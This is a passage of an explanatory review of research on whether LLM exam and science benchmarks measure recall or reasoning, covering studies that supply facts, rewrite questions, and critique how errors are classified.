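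Other recall questions on the same exam were among the easiest. One asks which finding best supports a diagnosis of sleep apnoea in a man who snores and is drowsy during the day, and almost every candidate learns that obesity is a major risk factor. Reasoning questions vary just as much in difficulty. On the medical licensing exam, the easiest fifth includes questions that require one calculation from a table of test results. The hardest fifth on the physician assistants' exam includes a question about a very drowsy woman who has been binge drinking. She seems to need a breathing tube, but her gag reflex still works, and the right answer is to give fluids. The candidate has to judge which of these ordinary facts matters most.

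These patterns are hypotheses about what people find difficult, and no medical educator has checked them. Five commercial models ranked new questions by difficulty less accurately when Xiong and colleagues gave them the descriptions. One description also includes a warning against treating a fact as easy because it seems elementary to the model. This is a real risk when using a model to sort exam questions, since *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate how hard questions were for people.

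A model may easily answer a question about a rare fact if it has stored that fact, but otherwise be unable to answer it. A model that lacks many such facts could do worse on recall than on reasoning, so its overall score would understate its reasoning.

The share of questions that every model answers correctly therefore can't be used as the recall share. Putting that share, 0.807, into the earlier formula for the lowest possible reasoning accuracy gives 78.8% for GPT-5.2, which is its score on the remaining 160 Spanish questions, not its accuracy on reasoning questions. About 84% of its correct answers were to questions that every configuration got right, and these probably include many of the answers that Claude Opus labelled as clinical reasoning. The remaining 160 questions include some with missing pictures and probably others that depend on a rare fact.

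## Korean exams, with new questions that need the same knowledge

A model can get a reasoning question wrong because it lacks a fact or because it misapplies the facts it has. Ordinary exams can't separate these causes, because the questions that take more reasoning usually also draw on different facts. To hold the facts fixed, Kim and colleagues took questions from Korean exams, listed the facts behind each one, and wrote new questions that need only those facts but make them harder to apply. When the researchers supplied the facts, three Korean models made less than half as many errors on the new questions.

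### How much of three Korean benchmarks is recall

The researchers first audited 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks. CLIcK tests Korean language and culture, KMMLU-Redux draws on technical qualification exams, and KMMLU-Pro on licensing exams for 14 professions. They labelled each question by the knowledge it needs, from none (K0) through everyday knowledge (K1) and school knowledge (K2) to specialised professional knowledge (K3). They also labelled its application level, meaning how hard it is to connect that knowledge to the case in the question.

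The table shows how one rule of labour law, that an employer must give 30 days' notice of dismissal, could appear at each application level. The examples for A1 to A3 are the researchers' own.

| Level | What the test-taker has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recall a fact that is itself the answer | How many days' notice must an employer give? |
| A1 | Match a rule to a case that plainly states the relevant condition | An employer dismisses someone on the spot, with no notice. |
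| A2 | Judge whether the case meets the condition of a single rule | An employer tells someone not to come in from a month's time. Is that enough notice? |
| A3 | Decide which of several competing rules governs the case | The worker may have committed serious misconduct, which allows dismissal without notice. |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned the labels. Language models tend to do worse in Korean than in English, and a model that can't solve a question may misjudge what solving it requires. The researchers therefore gave GPT-5.4 the correct answer to each question and had it write a worked solution, which it then used when choosing the labels. As a check, they removed the stated answers from 150 solutions, and GPT-5.4 could still answer all 150 questions correctly using the remaining text. With only the questions and options, it answered 118 correctly. This suggests the solutions contained useful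 information, though individual steps could still be false.

Two people also labelled 60 questions without seeing the solutions. On application level, GPT-5.4 matched a person's label 69.2% of the time on average, while the two people matched each other 56.7% of the time. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.69 between the model and the people and 0.60 between the two people. The model's agreement with the people fell to 0.47 when it had no worked solutions. On the knowledge labels, though, it agreed with them more without solutions (0.67) than with them (0.56).

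Recall alone was enough to answer 61.1% of the questions. The share was 50.6% in KMMLU-Pro, about 60% in CLIcK and 73.6% in KMMLU-Redux. Of all the questions, 39.6% need professional knowledge but only require the test-taker to recall it.

The 61.1% figure depends on how well GPT-5.4 separates A0 questions from the other levels, and the human check included only 15 questions that GPT-5.4 had labelled A0. The figure also depends on what counts as recall. A1 questions take little working out, and counting them as recall would raise the share to 71.5%.

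### How three Korean models fail

K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, three models developed in Korea, answered all the questions with written reasoning and gave 5,808 wrong answers in total. GPT-5.4 used this reasoning to sort the errors by main cause. In a knowledge failure, the model gets a fact wrong or leaves out one it needs. In an application failure, it has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it, most often by misjudging whether a rule covers the case.

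| Level | Questions | Average accuracy | Knowledge failures | Application failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | 4,482 | 74.5% | 69.8% | 21.1% |
| A1 | 767 | 88.5% | 41.5% | 36.6% |
| A2 | 884 | 75.1% | 40.5% | 41.9% |
| A3 | 1,207 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |

The last two columns are shares of the wrong answers at each level. The remaining errors came from unusable outputs and faulty questions. Application failures include overlooking a "not" in the question, which may explain some of the 21.1% on recall questions.

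Accuracy falls from 88.5% at A1 to 60.0% at A3. The models got 74.5% of recall questions right, about the same as at A2 and less than at A1. The three higher levels average 72.3%, so the overall score of 73.6% overstates the models' accuracy on those questions by only 1.3 points, despite the large share of recall questions.

Kim and colleagues warn against reading the drop from A1 to A3 as the effect of harder application, because the questions also need different knowledge. Specialised knowledge is needed for 40.3% of A1 questions and 77.3% of A3 questions. KMMLU-Pro supplies 72.8% of the A3 questions but at most 33.4% at any other level. The drop could therefore come from the different mix of questions at each level, like the gap in the pooled biomedical benchmarks.

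The failure labels are also less clear-cut than they look. The researchers gave K-EXAONE and Solar Open the relevant facts for 702 questions and let them try again. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had attributed to a wrongly recalled fact, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of the errors in which, according to GPT-5.4, the model had stated the right rule but misjudged its scope. Some of these corrections may come from having a second attempt, but supplying facts should not fix so many errors if the models already had those facts.

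### Writing a harder question from the same facts

One source question, from KMMLU-Redux, is about how fire investigators recover an accelerant, a substance used to spread a fire. It describes hanging charcoal in the space above fire debris in a closed container, and asks what this method is called. The answer is adsorption, in which vapour sticks to the surface of the charcoal. The other options are the headspace method, solvent extraction and steam distillation. The researchers labelled the question A1 because it describes the procedure outright.

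GPT-5.5 first listed the facts behind the question, including those behind the wrong options. One fact was that catching vapour on charcoal or activated carbon is adsorption. Another was that the headspace method collects or analyses the gas above the sample itself. The list also described how the facts were related and what knowledge was off limits. Across all the source questions, the lists had 4 to 17 facts, with a median of 8.

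GPT-5.5 then wrote new questions from the list. In the A2 version, an analyst hangs a metal mesh holding small black carbon granules inside the lid of a jar, keeps the jar warm, and later analyses only the mesh. The question no longer mentions charcoal, so the test-taker has to infer what the granules are for.

In the A3 version, the case contains evidence for all four methods. The container sits in a hot water bath and droplets form inside its lid, as in steam distillation. A piece of activated carbon hangs in the space above the debris, which suggests the headspace method. The analyst later puts the carbon in a solvent, which suggests solvent extraction. The right answer is still adsorption, because the carbon captures the vapour before the analyst uses the solvent.

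Each candidate question then went through two automatic checks. GPT-5.5 judged it against eleven criteria, such as whether it had exactly one right answer, needed no outside facts and offered no shortcut. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, also tried the question, and the researchers treated it as too easy if GPT-5-nano answered correctly. If a question failed, GPT-5.5 could revise it once.

Professional annotators made the final check. They judged whether each question read naturally and whether its form gave away the answer. Then, given the list of facts, they judged whether those facts supported the answer. One question, for example, asked who was responsible for a road sign in a county that had moved from a province to a metropolitan city. The question described the old province's name as outdated, so a careful reader who knew no law could rule out the two options that mentioned the province.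 GPT-5.5 rewrote those options.

Of 1,964 candidates, 623 passed the automatic checks. The annotators reviewed 301 of these and accepted 287, including 35 after another revision. The final set has 78 questions at A2 and 209 at A3, from 165 source questions. The set would probably have been larger if the annotators had reviewed the other 322.

The researchers also had GPT-5.5 write 108 candidate questions without a list of facts, telling it only to keep to the knowledge in the source question. In its own audit, GPT-5.5 judged that 20.4% of these needed outside facts, compared with 1.9% of 108 candidates it had written from a list.

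The answer keys are a weaker point, since GPT-5.5 both wrote and audited them, and the annotators were not subject experts. Rejecting questions that GPT-5-nano answered "correctly" could even favour faulty keys, because if the key is wrong, a model that solves the question properly counts as wrong, so the question stays in. But when the two strongest models tested had all the supporting statements, they agreed with the keys on 95.5% and 97.9% of questions, so nearly all the keys at least follow from those statements.

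### Eight models with and without the facts

Eight models answered the new questions under three conditions. In the first, they saw only the question and its options. The second added three statements of fact drawn from the list, and the third added several more statements (usually about five) on how the facts apply. GPT-5.4 wrote the statements from the list without seeing the individual questions. The table gives accuracy under each condition, partly calculated from the paper's error counts.

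| Model | A2, question only | A2, with facts | A3, question only | A3, with facts | A3, with facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 50.0% | 92.3% | 45.5% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| A.X K1 | 56.4% | 84.6% | 37.3% | 64.6% | 79.9% |
| Solar Open | 41.0% | 83.3% | 28.2% | 62.7% | 77.0% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6% | 47.4% | 23.4% | 36.8% | 50.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1% | 91.0% | 60.3% | 81.3% | 87.6% |
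| Qwen3.5 | 76.9% | 94.9% | 68.9% | 80.9% | 87.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3% | 98.7% | 81.8% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0% | 100.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% |

Supplying the facts cut the three Korean models' errors by about three quarters at A2 (from 119 to 31) and by about half at A3 (from 395 to 203). Yet GPT-5.4 had classed only 25.2% of the A2 errors and 19.5% of the A3 errors as knowledge failures. Either many of the labels are wrong, or being given the facts helps even a model that already knows them. The *ImplicitHop* experiment supports the second explanation, since its models combined two facts far more reliably when both were in the prompt.

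The gains in the last column are also hard to interpret. On the A3 fire question, A.X K1 first chose the headspace method because the carbon had collected vapour in the space above the debris. It switched to solvent extraction when given the definitions of all four methods. It chose adsorption only after reading that the method depends on the principle of recovery rather than the location, and that catching vapour on activated carbon counts as adsorption.

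Kim and colleagues treat that last piece of help as support for applying knowledge, but a forensic chemist might call it a fact about how the field classifies methods. A model that had never learned it would have had to guess. The three statements of fact also condense a list that typically has eight. So some of the errors that remained after the models saw the facts may still have come from missing knowledge.

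The strongest models had few such errors. GPT-6.1 Sol got 92.3% of the A3 questions right with no help, slightly more than at A2. It may have had an advantage because another OpenAI model wrote the questions. Aya Expanse's scores understate its ability because the researchers couldn't extract an answer from 15.6% of its responses.

### Which findings survive the selection

The researchers chose nearly all the source questions because at least two of the three Korean models had got them wrong, and then rejected new questions that GPT-5-nano got right. The accuracy figures therefore don't measure how well models handle such questions in general. The Korean models averaged about 33% on the 165 source questions, compared with 73.6% on the full benchmarks. They averaged about 40% on the new questions, even though GPT-5.5 had written those to be harder. The choice of source questions that the models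 had already failed explains the higher score on the new ones better than any real difference in difficulty does.

The selection also weakens one of the paper's main findings about errors. For 30 source questions, the researchers had new questions at both A2 and A3, so they could compare questions at three levels that require the same facts. Among the Korean models' errors, the share of application failures rose from 37.3% on the A1 source questions to 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3.

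Part of this rise follows from how GPT-5.5 wrote the questions. Its instructions required every wrong option to match a specific mistake, either applying a competing rule or misjudging the condition of the right one. A model that chooses such an option will seem to have misapplied its knowledge, even if it was only guessing. At application level A2, 67.2% of errors across all the new questions were application failures, compared with 41.9% in the original benchmarks, so application level can't account for that difference.

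The evidence that A3 questions are harder than A2 questions is somewhat stronger. On the same 30 sets of facts, seven of the eight models scored lower at A3, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored the same at both levels. Only A.X K1's drop, from 51.7% to 21.7%, was statistically significant, and the researchers did not correct for running eight tests.

GPT-5-nano also did better on A2 than on A3 before any candidates were rejected. It correctly answered 74.2% of the A2 candidates based on A1 questions and 63.8% of the A3 candidates. The two sets aren't fully matched, because some lists of facts couldn't support an A3 question. But the screening removed more of the A2 candidates than of the A3 candidates as too easy, so it probably narrowed the gap in the final set instead of creating it.

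Each model answered the same questions with and without the supplied facts, so the benefit of supplying them is real for these questions. It is probably larger than it would be on an ordinary exam, because questions that the Korean models had failed are more likely to involve facts they didn't know. The finding that supplied facts help less at A3 is also uncertain, because the researchers compared all the A2 questions with all the A3 questions, most of which came from different sources.

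A side experiment suggests that knowledge matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 wrote new questions from 12 source questions that all three Korean models had answered correctly. GPT-5-nano got about 87% of these new questions right, compared with about 60% of new questions based on ones that all three models had missed. Making familiar facts harder to apply was usually not enough to make even a weak model fail.

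### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) had earlier held the subject fixed in a simpler way, by asking models to define a concept and then use it. Their paper, *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, is named after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them. In its opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fills a gap in a poem with a word that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the word doesn't rhyme.

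Their argument begins with why exams work for people. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. Because people misunderstand a concept in only a few predictable ways, a handful of well-chosen questions can rule out every misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone. If f* is the correct interpretation of a concept, and H is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, then S is a keystone set when

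f in H, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, together imply f = f*

A model may interpret a concept in a way that no person would. It could then answer every question correctly on an exam built for people and still apply the concept wrongly elsewhere, so passing the exam would not show that it understood the concept.

To test this, the researchers took 32 concepts from literary techniques, game theory and psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task for each concept it had defined correctly.

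| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | about 27.5% |
| Generate | Write a game in which one player has a strictly dominant strategy | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a missing section | 40% |

The paper gives the classification figure as 0.55, because it doubles the error rate on that task so that guessing scores 1.

The generation tasks often required more than understanding the concept. One type of prompt asked for a three-by-three game with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, in which no player can gain without another losing, and sometimes also required every payoff to be different. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on such a task. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, while no model failed more than 27% of those on psychological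 biases.

A definition also leaves out much of the knowledge that a task needs. To recognise a slant rhyme, a model has to know how the words sound as well as what a slant rhyme is. The experiment therefore keeps the concept the same across tasks but not the other facts they require, whereas Kim and colleagues tried to list everything their questions required.

The study has no human comparison group. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a similar concern with examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. They also simulated a stricter test, in which a model had to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and found that this improved its later performance only modestly. But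 without people's scores on the same tasks, the error rates can't show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't.

A second experiment in the study used questions from MMLU. When a model answered one correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them, and then grade its answers. They also had it grade versions of those answers in which it had deliberately included a subtle mistake. The grade differed from the expected one about 31% of the time. A right answer on MMLU therefore didn't guarantee consistent answers on the same topic, although a mismatch could come from a mistake in writing, answering or grading the new question.

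All of these models are now old. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, agree with themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 for their own deliberately invalid ones. These scores don't measure whether the models used the concepts correctly, since a model can agree with its own mistake. On medical cases, the more consistent models tended to repeat more of the errors that physicians had identified.

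## Science benchmarks, with the needed facts supplied

Other researchers have given models the facts they need to answer science and finance questions, much as Kim and colleagues did for Korean exams. If this corrects a mistake, the model probably lacked a fact or couldn't retrieve it; otherwise, its reasoning is the more likely cause. In the two-factor model, supplying the facts raises the chance that the language model knows them to nearly 1, so the resulting accuracy is an estimate of the chance that it reasons correctly.

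Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, gave models the facts needed for science benchmark questions and concluded that recall is a critical bottleneck. The facts helped every model tested. But they came from a stronger model's solutions, so some probably revealed part of the reasoning too.

### How supplied facts can give away the reasoning

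The *GPQA* page in Inspect Evals, the UK government's library of model tests, gives an example question from the GPQA benchmark. Two quantum states have lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and the test-taker must choose an energy difference large enough to tell them apart. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts. A state with a shorter lifetime has a less precisely defined energy. The spread in energy is roughly the reduced Planck constant divided by the lifetime, or about 7 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts for the shorter-lived state, so only 10⁻⁴ is large enough.

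A researcher might supply the relation between lifetime and energy uncertainty as a fact. But a student can know this relation and not think to use it, because the question never mentions uncertainty. If the relation is supplied, the student only has to do a division and a comparison. A correct answer then makes it look as if the student had forgotten the relation, when they had failed to judge which rule applies.

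Supplied information can even contain the answer. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave models intermediate results for mathematics problems. They left one set out of their main analysis because every group of problems they had repaired in that set included an intermediate result equivalent to the final answer.

A second attempt can also succeed by luck. In the same study, models had eight attempts at each problem. They had failed to solve 18 groups of problems with any kind of help, but in eight new attempts they solved at least one problem in 11 of those groups. Researchers therefore also need to rerun the original question without the facts, and count only how much better models do with the facts than on that rerun.

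*ChemExplain* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, tested whether supplying the needed facts helped two models correct their mistakes. Its researchers sorted the mistakes by cause, using the models' written reasoning. On a rerun with no added facts, the models corrected 16.7% and 13.3% of the mistakes blamed on missing knowledge. With the relevant chemistry in the prompt, they corrected 70.0% and 65.6%. The models also made mistakes by misjudging which feature was mainly responsible for an effect. They corrected 14.0% and 12.0% of these with no added facts, and only 19.0% and 16.0% when given both the chemistry and a description of the structures. Most of these mistakes therefore persisted when the facts were available, whereas Kim and colleagues found that supplied facts fixed most of the errors they had labelled as misapplied knowledge.

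### Picking out science questions that need more reasoning

Li and colleagues first combined ten science benchmarks into a collection called SciReas. The benchmarks are GPQA, SuperGPQA, LabBench, OlympiadBench, SciBench, SciRIFF, UGPhysics, SciEval, SciKnowEval and the science subjects of MMLU-Pro. The researchers looked at 20 questions from each candidate topic and kept the topic only if all 20 needed both specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning. To save money, they used only a sample of the questions from the largest benchmarks, which left 15,567 questions in total.

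Some of these questions were still easy for anyone who knew the relevant fact. To find the ones that needed more reasoning, the researchers ran OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much a model writes before answering. They kept questions that either model got wrong at low effort and right at high effort. Since a model has the same stored knowledge at both settings, they attributed the improvement to the extra reasoning. The resulting subset, SciReas-Pro, has 1,260 questions, about 8% of the total.

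The 8% is not the share of questions that need reasoning. The method excludes any question that both models solved at low effort, however much reasoning it took, and any question that neither model solved. It may also include some recall questions, since longer reasoning can help a model retrieve a fact, and some questions that a model got right the second time by luck.

The published counts don't quite fit the selection rule either. On SciBench's 692 questions, o3-mini's score rose from 46.0% at low effort to 66.3% at high effort. At least 140 questions must therefore have gone from wrong to right, but the subset contains only 40 SciBench questions. Either the researchers applied another filter that the paper doesn't describe, or the scores and the subset came from different runs.

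Still, the subset seems to contain harder reasoning. In blind comparisons with other SciReas questions, GPT-4.1 rated the SciReas-Pro question as needing more reasoning 71% of the time. The gap between GPT-5's scores at low and high reasoning effort was 3.0 points on the full collection and 12.2 on the subset, even though GPT-5 wasn't used to choose the subset. Much of this reasoning is probably calculation. A simple search for numbers classified 93% of the subset as mathematical, compared with 64% of the classified questions in the full collection.

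### Moving facts from one model to another

In KRUX, the researchers' method for supplying facts, a source model first answers a question with written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 then extracts general facts from that reasoning and rewrites each as a sentence that makes sense by itself. Finally, the researchers put these facts before the original question and give both to the model they are testing.

They tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and versions of each that they had trained further on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions. They trained some versions only on mathematics solutions and others on both mathematics and science solutions. The table shows each model's accuracy when given facts from its own reasoning and when given facts from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

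| Model | GPQA, own facts | GPQA, R1's facts | MMLU-Pro, own facts | MMLU-Pro, R1's facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen, maths training | 39.5% | 53.5% | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen, maths and science training | 40.8% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 71.6% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% | 47.7% | 60.5% |
| Llama, maths training | 36.2% | 53.8% | 59.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama, maths and science training | 39.4% | 54.7% | 63.8% | 72.7% |

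Li and colleagues stress that the base models with DeepSeek-R1's facts beat the reasoning-trained versions without them by at least 10%. That figure is relative, and on GPQA the lead over the best reasoning-trained version was about 6 percentage points for Qwen and 4 for Llama. The lead didn't hold for Llama on MMLU-Pro, where the base model scored 60.5% with DeepSeek-R1's facts and the version trained on mathematics and science scored 63.8% with its own facts.

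How much recall seems to limit the models depends on the measure used. On GPQA, supplying facts from DeepSeek-R1 removed only about a fifth of each base model's errors. But these models started close to the 25% expected from blind guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, Qwen's score rises from 12% to 30%, so the facts more than doubled the share of questions it could answer without guessing.

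Some of the remaining errors may come from false or incomplete lists of facts rather than from poor reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also gets questions wrong, and the paper doesn't mention removing facts taken from its failed solutions.

A more serious problem is that the supplied facts can hint at the answer. One GPQA question describes a treatment that uses a Morpholino, a synthetic molecule that makes a cell skip a faulty section of a gene. It asks which of four structures is not involved, and one option is R-loops. DeepSeek-R1's list of facts extracted from Qwen's reasoning includes the statement that using a Morpholino in this way doesn't involve R-loops, which answers the question rather than supplying a general fact. The researchers report that none of the lists they reviewed from 300 solutions gave away any part of the final answer, but this example from their paper suggests that the review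 was too lenient.

The researchers also gave each base model the facts from its own reasoning, expecting its score to change if the lists contained answers or solution steps. The scores barely changed, but this test would miss the most important kind of leak. If a list contains the answer Qwen had already chosen, Qwen will choose it again and get the same score. A list that contains DeepSeek-R1's answer could raise Qwen's score a lot, because DeepSeek-R1 is right more often.

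Another check mixed the facts for each MMLU-Pro question with facts from five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. Li and colleagues take the remaining gains as evidence that the lists contain general knowledge. But the original facts were still in the prompt, including any that gave away the answer. Supplying only the facts from the other questions would have been a useful comparison.

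The researchers also tested whether training on mathematics helps a model to recall science. They wrote multiple-choice questions about the facts that the maths-trained Qwen had used in its reasoning. The original Qwen answered these about as accurately, scoring 82.5% on those from MMLU-Pro against 81.5% for the maths-trained version. When they gave the original model those facts as a list, its MMLU-Pro score rose from 59.0% to 63.7%, more than half the way to the maths-trained version's 66.9%. The mathematics training had apparently made Qwen better at recalling relevant facts it had already stored. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that models store many facts they can't readily recall, though hints in the lists could explain some of the gain here too.

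### Adding formulas to finance questions

In *FinEval-KR*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how knowledge affects models' answers to 200 finance questions that each need a single formula. In one question, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the start of 2022, and the investment is worth 67,000 yuan by 7 April 2025. The question asks for the compound annual growth rate, but also includes several irrelevant figures, such as the average dividend yield of similar funds.

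The models first answered the question without help. The researchers then added the relevant quantities and their values, and finally the formula. When they left out useful information, they replaced it with a similar amount of irrelevant text to keep the prompts about the same length.

| Model | Question only | With values | With values and formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
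| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Reading the table from right to left shows the effect of taking knowledge away. Dou and colleagues conclude that knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for reasoning, because GPT-4o still got 7.5% of the questions wrong with all the help.

However, only the formula is clearly something to recall. Supplying it added 12 points to GPT-4o's score, and supplying the values added 16. Picking out those values from the irrelevant figures is part of working out the answer, so most of the improvement came from help with something other than recall.

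The supplied values can also settle an ambiguity in the question. In the fund example, the researchers supplied a period of exactly three years, which gives a growth rate of about 10.2%. But the dates are closer to three years and three months apart, which gives about 9.4%. A model that counted the extra months would seem to need the supplied values, even though its reasoning was arguably better than the reasoning behind the answer key.

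The remaining 7.5% represents 15 questions on which GPT-4o only had to put given numbers into a given formula, so it doesn't measure how often the model reasons badly about finance. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 12%, and some of the mistakes may be in the answer key.

Dou and colleagues built a larger test of 9,782 questions on the same principle. When a model makes a mistake, a second model, the judge, finds the first wrong step and supplies the missing knowledge. If the first model then gets the answer right, or goes wrong only at a later step, the judge classifies the original mistake as a knowledge error. If it fails at the same step, the judge classifies the mistake as a reasoning error. Finance experts who reviewed a sample agreed with 93% of these decisions.

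But the judge can correct a mistake instead of supplying a missing fact. In one example, a model uses a yearly interest rate to calculate monthly loan payments, and the judge responds that the calculation requires the monthly rate. A model that already had this knowledge but failed to convert the rate could now fix its mistake, and the judge would count the error as missing knowledge.

The researchers calculate a reasoning score by leaving out the mistakes they attribute to knowledge:

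reasoning score = correct answers / (all questions − knowledge errors)

GPT-4o got 68.5% of the questions right and had a reasoning score of 80.7%. These figures imply that it missed about 15% of the questions because it lacked knowledge and about 16% because it reasoned poorly. DeepSeek-R1 made far fewer mistakes, but they were also split about evenly, with errors on roughly 7% of the questions attributed to missing knowledge and 6% to poor reasoning.

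Dou and colleagues found that models with higher reasoning scores also had higher accuracy, and took this as evidence that reasoning is crucial for success. But the two would tend to rise together anyway, because the number of correct answers is the numerator of the reasoning score. The even split between the two kinds of mistake is more informative, although the judge's corrections probably make the share attributed to knowledge too large.

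### What GPQA tests

Researchers disagree about whether GPQA tests recall or reasoning. According to *Teaching LLM to Reason* (2025), Rein and colleagues built it to help human experts develop ways of overseeing AI systems that may surpass them. This work requires questions whose answers a capable non-expert can't easily check, and such questions could depend on obscure facts, difficult reasoning or both.

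Vals AI describes GPQA's questions as requiring deep understanding and reasoning "rather than fact recall or search". Epoch AI treats GPQA as the emblematic reasoning benchmark, but Inspect Evals calls it a "STEM Knowledge Challenge". The newsletter From the New World argues most directly that GPQA tests recall. In its view, GPQA can't be a reasoning benchmark because its designers made sure that clever people from other fields would fail, so it measures highly specific expertise and the ability to retrieve it.

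The non-experts' failure shows that the questions need specialist knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough, because they would also fail a question that needs both an obscure fact and a long calculation. They did badly even with access to the web. If the questions needed only facts, searching should have helped more, though a non-expert may not know what to search for.

GPQA probably contains a mixture of recall and reasoning questions, even though Thapa and colleagues' classifier labelled nearly all of its biology and health questions as recall. In one worked example from the original GPQA paper, which Vals AI includes in its prompts, a chemist complains that "my compounds are on top of each other". Anyone who has used chromatography, a method of separating chemicals, will recognise this as a complaint about compounds of similar polarity. Another example says that one person in 400 has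 a cancer caused by a recessive gene, and asks how many people carry the gene but are not expected to develop the cancer. A test-taker needs a standard genetics formula and then several steps to reach the answer, 38 in 400.

People who think GPQA tests reasoning can point to the higher scores of reasoning models. In Vals AI's results for the GPQA Diamond subset, Grok 4 Fast scored 62.1% in its ordinary version and 85.4% in its reasoning version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67.4% to 75.3% with its reasoning mode on, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 85.9%. These comparisons probably understate the effect of reasoning, because Vals AI asked every model to reason step by step, even with the reasoning mode off. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5 points lower with the mode on, but it wrote about the same amount either way.

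The same table casts doubt on the near-chance GPQA scores that Sprague and colleagues reported in 2024. GPT-4o was one of the models they tested, and Vals AI measured it at 50% or more on the Diamond subset. This suggests that the earlier test had a problem, rather than that the questions were too hard for models of that time.

But reasoning also helps models recall facts. Calderon and colleagues found that even GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% to 34% of the tested facts when answering directly, but only 11% to 12% when they could reason first. A gain of similar size on GPQA could therefore come from better recall.

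The pattern across subjects is slightly more helpful. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models benefited greatly from working step by step in physics but still lagged in chemistry and biology. Better recall alone wouldn't obviously help more in physics, which involves more calculation. In Li and colleagues' subset, however, extra effort made the difference on 17% of GPQA's chemistry questions and only 4% of its physics questions. Physics questions may need some reasoning that these models already do at low effort, while chemistry questions may need longer reasoning.

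Supplying information also helps, as the recall side would expect. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) added retrieved text to a model's prompts and reported relative gains of 2.7%, 12.8% and 36.3% on three parts of GPQA. This text wasn't written for particular questions, so it was less likely than the KRUX lists to lay out a solution. The uneven gains suggest that missing facts matter much more in some subjects than in others.

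### Which evidence could settle the dispute

GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond when the benchmark came out. By September 2026, the best models in Vals AI's table had reached about 95%, above the 81.3% that *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* reports for human experts. We can't tell from these scores whether the models passed the experts by learning more facts, reasoning better, or both.

The most useful evidence so far comes from giving the original and maths-trained models the same facts from DeepSeek-R1. With those facts, the maths-trained models' lead on GPQA grew from 5.2 to 6.3 points for Qwen and from 7.1 to 10.2 for Llama. It should have shrunk if mathematics training helped only by improving recall. New scientific knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because the training included no science problems. The maths-trained models may still have recalled extra facts that weren't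 on the list, and they may have been better at using DeepSeek-R1's facts because they had learned from its solutions. Even so, the larger lead is hard to explain if GPQA tests only recall. Every model also gained a lot from the supplied facts, which is equally hard to explain if GPQA tests reasoning rather than recall, unless hints account for most of the gains.

Both findings come from small models that got barely half the questions right even with help, and the balance between recall and reasoning may be different for the best models. A model that scores 95% on GPQA Diamond makes only about nine mistakes, too few for a useful test of whether supplied facts would fix them. Researchers could instead have a top model answer without written reasoning and compare its scores with and without a list of facts that specialists had written and checked for hints. If the facts alone brought its score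 close to 95%, written reasoning would mostly be helping the model recall facts on GPQA. If the score stayed well below that, the model would need written reasoning for more than recall.

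## MedQA, with the correct answer removed from the options

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. All six models they tested lost between 9 and 38 points, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. The losses do show that the models often depended on seeing the right answer in the list. But some models avoid "none" options whatever the question, and a model can pass the altered test by recall alone.

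### One question in two versions

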